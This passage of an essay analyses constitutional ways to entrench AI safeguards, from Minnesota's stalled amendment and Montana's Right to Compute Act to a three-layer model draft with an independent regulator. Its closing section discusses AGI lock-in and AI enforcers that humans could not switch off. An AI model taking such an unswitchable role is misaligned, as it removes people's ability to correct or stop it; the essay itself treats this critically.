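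The bill was still in committee in mid-April, about a month before the legislature had to adjourn, and it apparently never reached the November ballot. Supporters would have to introduce it again in 2027.

Even if Minnesota voters had approved the amendment, federal law would have limited its effect in two ways. The First Amendment binds the states, so a user or a company could still have invoked it against Minnesota's government. A federal statute also overrides a conflicting state constitution, just as it overrides a state statute. In March 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to pass laws displacing many state rules on AI. If Congress does so, a simple majority there could override an AI safeguard in a state constitution, however many voters were needed to adopt it, because state entrenchment protects a safeguard only from that state's own politicians.

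### The right to compute

People who fear overregulation can also use entrenchment. Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act requires any government restriction on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. The act's one safeguard requires a risk management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure. In New Hampshire, a group led by state representative Keith Ammon proposed adding a similar right to the state constitution. Such an amendment needs approval from three fifths of all members of each house and then two thirds of the voters.

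A right to compute allows AI regulation but shifts the burden of proof to the state. Suppose a state required a license to train very large models. A company challenging the requirement would normally have to persuade a court that it was unreasonable, which is hard. Under a right to compute, the state would instead have to show that the license was necessary and that no less restrictive rule would work. Experts disagree about how dangerous advanced models are, and when they disagree, the side with the burden of proof tends to lose. The state might therefore be unable to justify the license until after a disaster.

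The case for a right to compute is reasonable, because computers are now as basic to speech and business as paper once was, and a government that required licenses for them could silence people it disliked. But a right limited to personal use would address that danger. The broad version would also protect the companies that train the largest models, and it would be harder to amend than the safeguards it blocked, since those would mostly be statutes. Like Minnesota's amendment, a state right to compute would yield to federal law, so Congress could still require licenses for large training runs in New Hampshire.

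Other proposals are closer to what Komaitis wants. In 2021 the German lawyer and writer Ferdinand von Schirach proposed new fundamental rights for Europe. One would entitle people to transparent, verifiable and fair algorithms and reserve important decisions for human beings. In Brazil, an amendment proposed in 2023 would add algorithmic transparency and mental integrity to the constitution's list of fundamental rights. Mexican legislators have proposed adding AI to the subjects on which their federal Congress may legislate, which would restrict nobody but could prevent disputes about who may regulate it.

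### Four kinds of safeguard

These proposals, and others that drafters might try, fall into four kinds.

| Kind | Example | Does it bind private developers? | Does it reach systems built abroad? | Does it date quickly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General principle | AI shall serve freedom and prosperity | Only if courts or parliament extend it to them | In the same indirect way | No, but its meaning can drift |
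| Specific ban | No AI system may launch a nuclear weapon | If the text covers everyone | Their use in the country, not their development | Slowly if it names an act, fast if it names a technology |
| Duty to regulate | The law shall provide for independent testing | Through the statute | If people sell or use them in the country | No, though the statute does |
| Protected regulator | An independent authority may suspend AI systems | If its powers extend to them | If people sell or use them in the country | No, if it can set its own numbers |

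Constitutions mostly restrain governments, so a drafter who wants to bind companies has to do so deliberately. The US constitution's ban on slavery applies to private persons as well as the state, as Prohibition did. Since 2001, the Greek constitution has extended its rights to dealings between private parties where appropriate. Article 5B would be in the part of the constitution that this rule covers, but it is not worded as a right, so Greek judges would have to decide what, if anything, to extend to private parties.

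A constitution cannot govern what happens in another country's data centers, but it can set conditions for entering the national market, as the AI Act does for companies outside the EU that offer AI systems inside it. These conditions work best on companies that want revenue from that market. They do little to control models that anyone can download for free, and nothing to control a foreign army's use of AI.

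A computing-power threshold is the clearest example of a rule that becomes outdated quickly. The United States chose 10²⁶ operations for its reporting duty in 2023. A year later the EU, with much the same concerns, chose 10²⁵ for its strictest rules on general-purpose models. Suppose developers find ways to train an equally capable model with a third of the computing each year. After five years, the length of the Greek waiting period, a model that originally took 10²⁶ operations would take 1/243 as many, or about 4 × 10²³, far below either threshold. Meanwhile, as chips became cheaper, more harmless models would exceed the thresholds.

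A threshold on the computing power used in training can also miss capable models. A developer can make a model more capable by training it on a larger model's answers, or by letting it use much more computing power while it works on a problem, without adding much to the training total that the threshold measures. The EU's drafters seem to have anticipated this, because the AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change the threshold without new legislation.

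In principle, a protected regulator seems the best of the four kinds, since it can bind companies, deal with imports and revise its own numbers, but governments can capture it. Greece's constitution already guarantees the existence of independent authorities, and a committee of senior parliamentarians chooses their members by a three-fifths majority. In September 2023, while the authority that protects the privacy of communications was investigating the surveillance of politicians and journalists, the committee replaced several of the authority's members by 16 of 27 votes. The opposition said this fell short, because three fifths of 27 is 16.2. Under the present revision, according to The Press Project, a parliamentary committee would choose members from lists of three drawn up by a council of experts. That might make capture harder, depending on who chooses the experts.

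### A draft in three layers

A drafter could combine these kinds of clause so that each makes up for another's weakness. The following illustrative draft applies tiered amendment to AI in an imaginary country with a single-chamber parliament and a constitutional court.

| Layer | Content | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Protected principle | Only a human being may make the final decision to kill or imprison a person or to certify an election. Human officials must be able to stop any AI system that a public body uses. | Two thirds of two successive parliaments, then a referendum |
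| Protected regulator | An independent authority may inspect and suspend any AI system that anyone makes, sells or uses in the country, including the state. If no statute sets technical limits, the authority sets them. | Two thirds of parliament, with no vote between an election and the new parliament's first meeting |
| Ordinary statute | Technical limits, such as a computing threshold and a list of required tests | A simple majority |

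Some of these details are meant to avoid other countries' mistakes. The rule about missing limits is in the second layer because a statute cannot protect itself, as New Zealand's electoral law shows. The rule also covers a parliament that never passes the required law. The ban on votes after an election would prevent a repeat of Germany's debt brake amendment of March 2025. Any tenth of parliament should be able to bring a case, because the courts might otherwise dismiss every challenge as abstract, as the Tokyo court did.

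The authority has nine members who serve single nine-year terms, and three leave every three years. The highest courts choose three members, the universities choose three, and parliament chooses three by a two-thirds vote. Even if a government controlled every appointment, it would need two rounds to appoint a majority. A government's four-year term usually contains one round but can contain two.

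Suppose a party wins 55% of the seats and wants an AI system to identify likely protesters so that the police can detain them before they act. It cannot amend the first two layers, so it repeals the statute, but then the authority's own limits take effect. A clever government would then weaken the authority without changing the text. It would cut the authority's budget, block parliament's three appointments so that seats stay empty, and classify the system as a military secret. The draft's second layer therefore needs to guarantee the budget, keep members in office until their successors arrive, and give inspectors security clearance.

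The wording of the principle poses a harder problem, because the police could have an officer glance at each name on the list for a few seconds, approve it, and claim that a human being had made the decision. A court could reject this as a sham, and the authority's inspectors could testify how long each approval took. That evidence is probably the most useful thing the second layer adds to the first. But nothing in the draft would stop the government from dismissing the judges, as Bukele's party did in El Salvador. The most one could hope for then is that the breach would be obvious enough to make people protest.

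Suppose a new method lets a model trained with 10²⁴ operations do what used to take 10²⁶. Parliament can lower the threshold by a simple majority, or replace it with tests of what models can do. If it does neither, the draft has a gap, because the authority sets limits only when no statute does, and the obsolete threshold is still in force. A better version would make every technical limit expire after two years unless parliament renewed it, so that the authority could set a new limit if parliament failed to act. This gives unelected experts a lot of power, but parliament can take it back at any time by passing a new limit, which seems an acceptable answer to the democratic objection.

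Some changes would also affect the principle, which assumes that human decisions can be distinguished from machine decisions. If judges came to rely on AI advice so heavily that they never departed from it, they would still sign every sentence, but the principle would have become a formality. Amendment rules cannot prevent this, because it happens without an amendment. The authority could at least make the drift visible by publishing how often officials overrule the systems they use.

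If a hostile neighbor deployed weapons that choose their own human targets and react faster than any soldier, the generals might want the same weapons, and most voters might agree. Under the draft, they would have to wait for an election and a referendum, perhaps for three years. The generals might instead build the weapons in secret, or the government might announce that a commander who switches a weapon on has made the final decision about everyone it later kills. Japan's government used roughly this kind of reinterpretation to justify having an army despite the constitution's ban on armed forces.

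Drafters could add an emergency exception, but Germany used one to suspend its debt brake for several years in a row. Keeping the principle narrow from the start would be better. The draft covers only decisions to kill a person, so the military could still use automatic systems to shoot down missiles and unmanned drones, where speed matters most. This removes only some of the pressure. If autonomous weapons that target people turned out to decide wars, I would not expect the principle to hold.

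Commercial rivalry is easier to handle. If foreign companies sell better models because they skip the tests, domestic companies will lobby for weaker tests, and a simple majority can grant them. That changes only the statute, which parliament can later tighten, and leaves the constitutional principle intact. The authority can also refuse foreign models that fail the tests, at least when the company selling them has something to lose by defying it. Overall, the draft protects citizens from their own government much better than from AI built abroad.

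### Would AI make rules last longer, or break them sooner?

Everything known about how long constitutions last comes from constitutions that people enforced. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do) could make institutions last far longer.

Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could use AI to pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps much longer, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. A detailed statement of its goals need never decay, because computers can store many copies of a digital file and correct errors by comparing them. The institution could also store an AI system that understood those goals at the start, and consult it whenever a dispute arose about what they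 meant. AI systems could do the work of officials, judges and soldiers. They would not grow old or retire, and copies could check one another for any change in their aims.

Each step would prevent one way that constitutional rules have failed. Japan's cabinet could have consulted a stored AI interpreter about what the drafters of Article 9 meant, assuming the drafters had agreed. If AI had judged constitutional cases in El Salvador, nobody could have replaced the judges with friendlier ones. Incorruptible AI enforcers stronger than the government could make an eternity clause permanent, along with any mistake in it. Jefferson objected to binding people for more than 19 years.

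The argument depends on large assumptions. Engineers would have to give AI systems lasting goals and confirm that they had done so, which they cannot yet do reliably. A single country's constitution would also lack the worldwide backing that the argument requires, so foreign rivals could still overthrow it. And a ruler could use the same technology to defy the constitution. Niger's army removed Tandja after he had defied the court, but a president whose soldiers were machines would face less risk of being removed this way.

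AI safeguards are especially hard to enforce with AI, because many of them exist to keep people in control of it. If people can switch off the enforcing system, the safeguard lasts only as long as they want it to, much as it does now. If they cannot, the enforcement itself violates the safeguard. AI could still help without having final authority, for instance by searching millions of official decisions for breaches and reporting them to a human court. That would make evasion easier to see, but someone would still have to act on the reports.

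The opposing view is that AI will shorten the life of rules by speeding up everything else. Elkins and colleagues suggested that rigid constitutions do badly when technology changes fast. By a rough calculation, if half of all constitutions end within 19 years, and AI made the shocks that end them five times as frequent, half would end within about four years. The factor of five is invented, and not every shock would speed up, since coups depend more on plotters than on technology. But even if shocks came only twice as often, half would end within nine and a half years.

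Faster technological change raises the gain from escaping a safeguard and leaves less time to build the interests and habits that protect older rules. Support for Social Security grew over decades, but a limit on AI might have two or three years before the technology it restricts becomes extremely valuable.

The two views are compatible because they may describe different periods. The pressure from faster change is already building, while enforcement by AI would require trustworthy systems and a decision to give them that power. A safeguard adopted in the 2020s would therefore depend on ordinary judges, regulators and voters to defend it through the years of fastest change.
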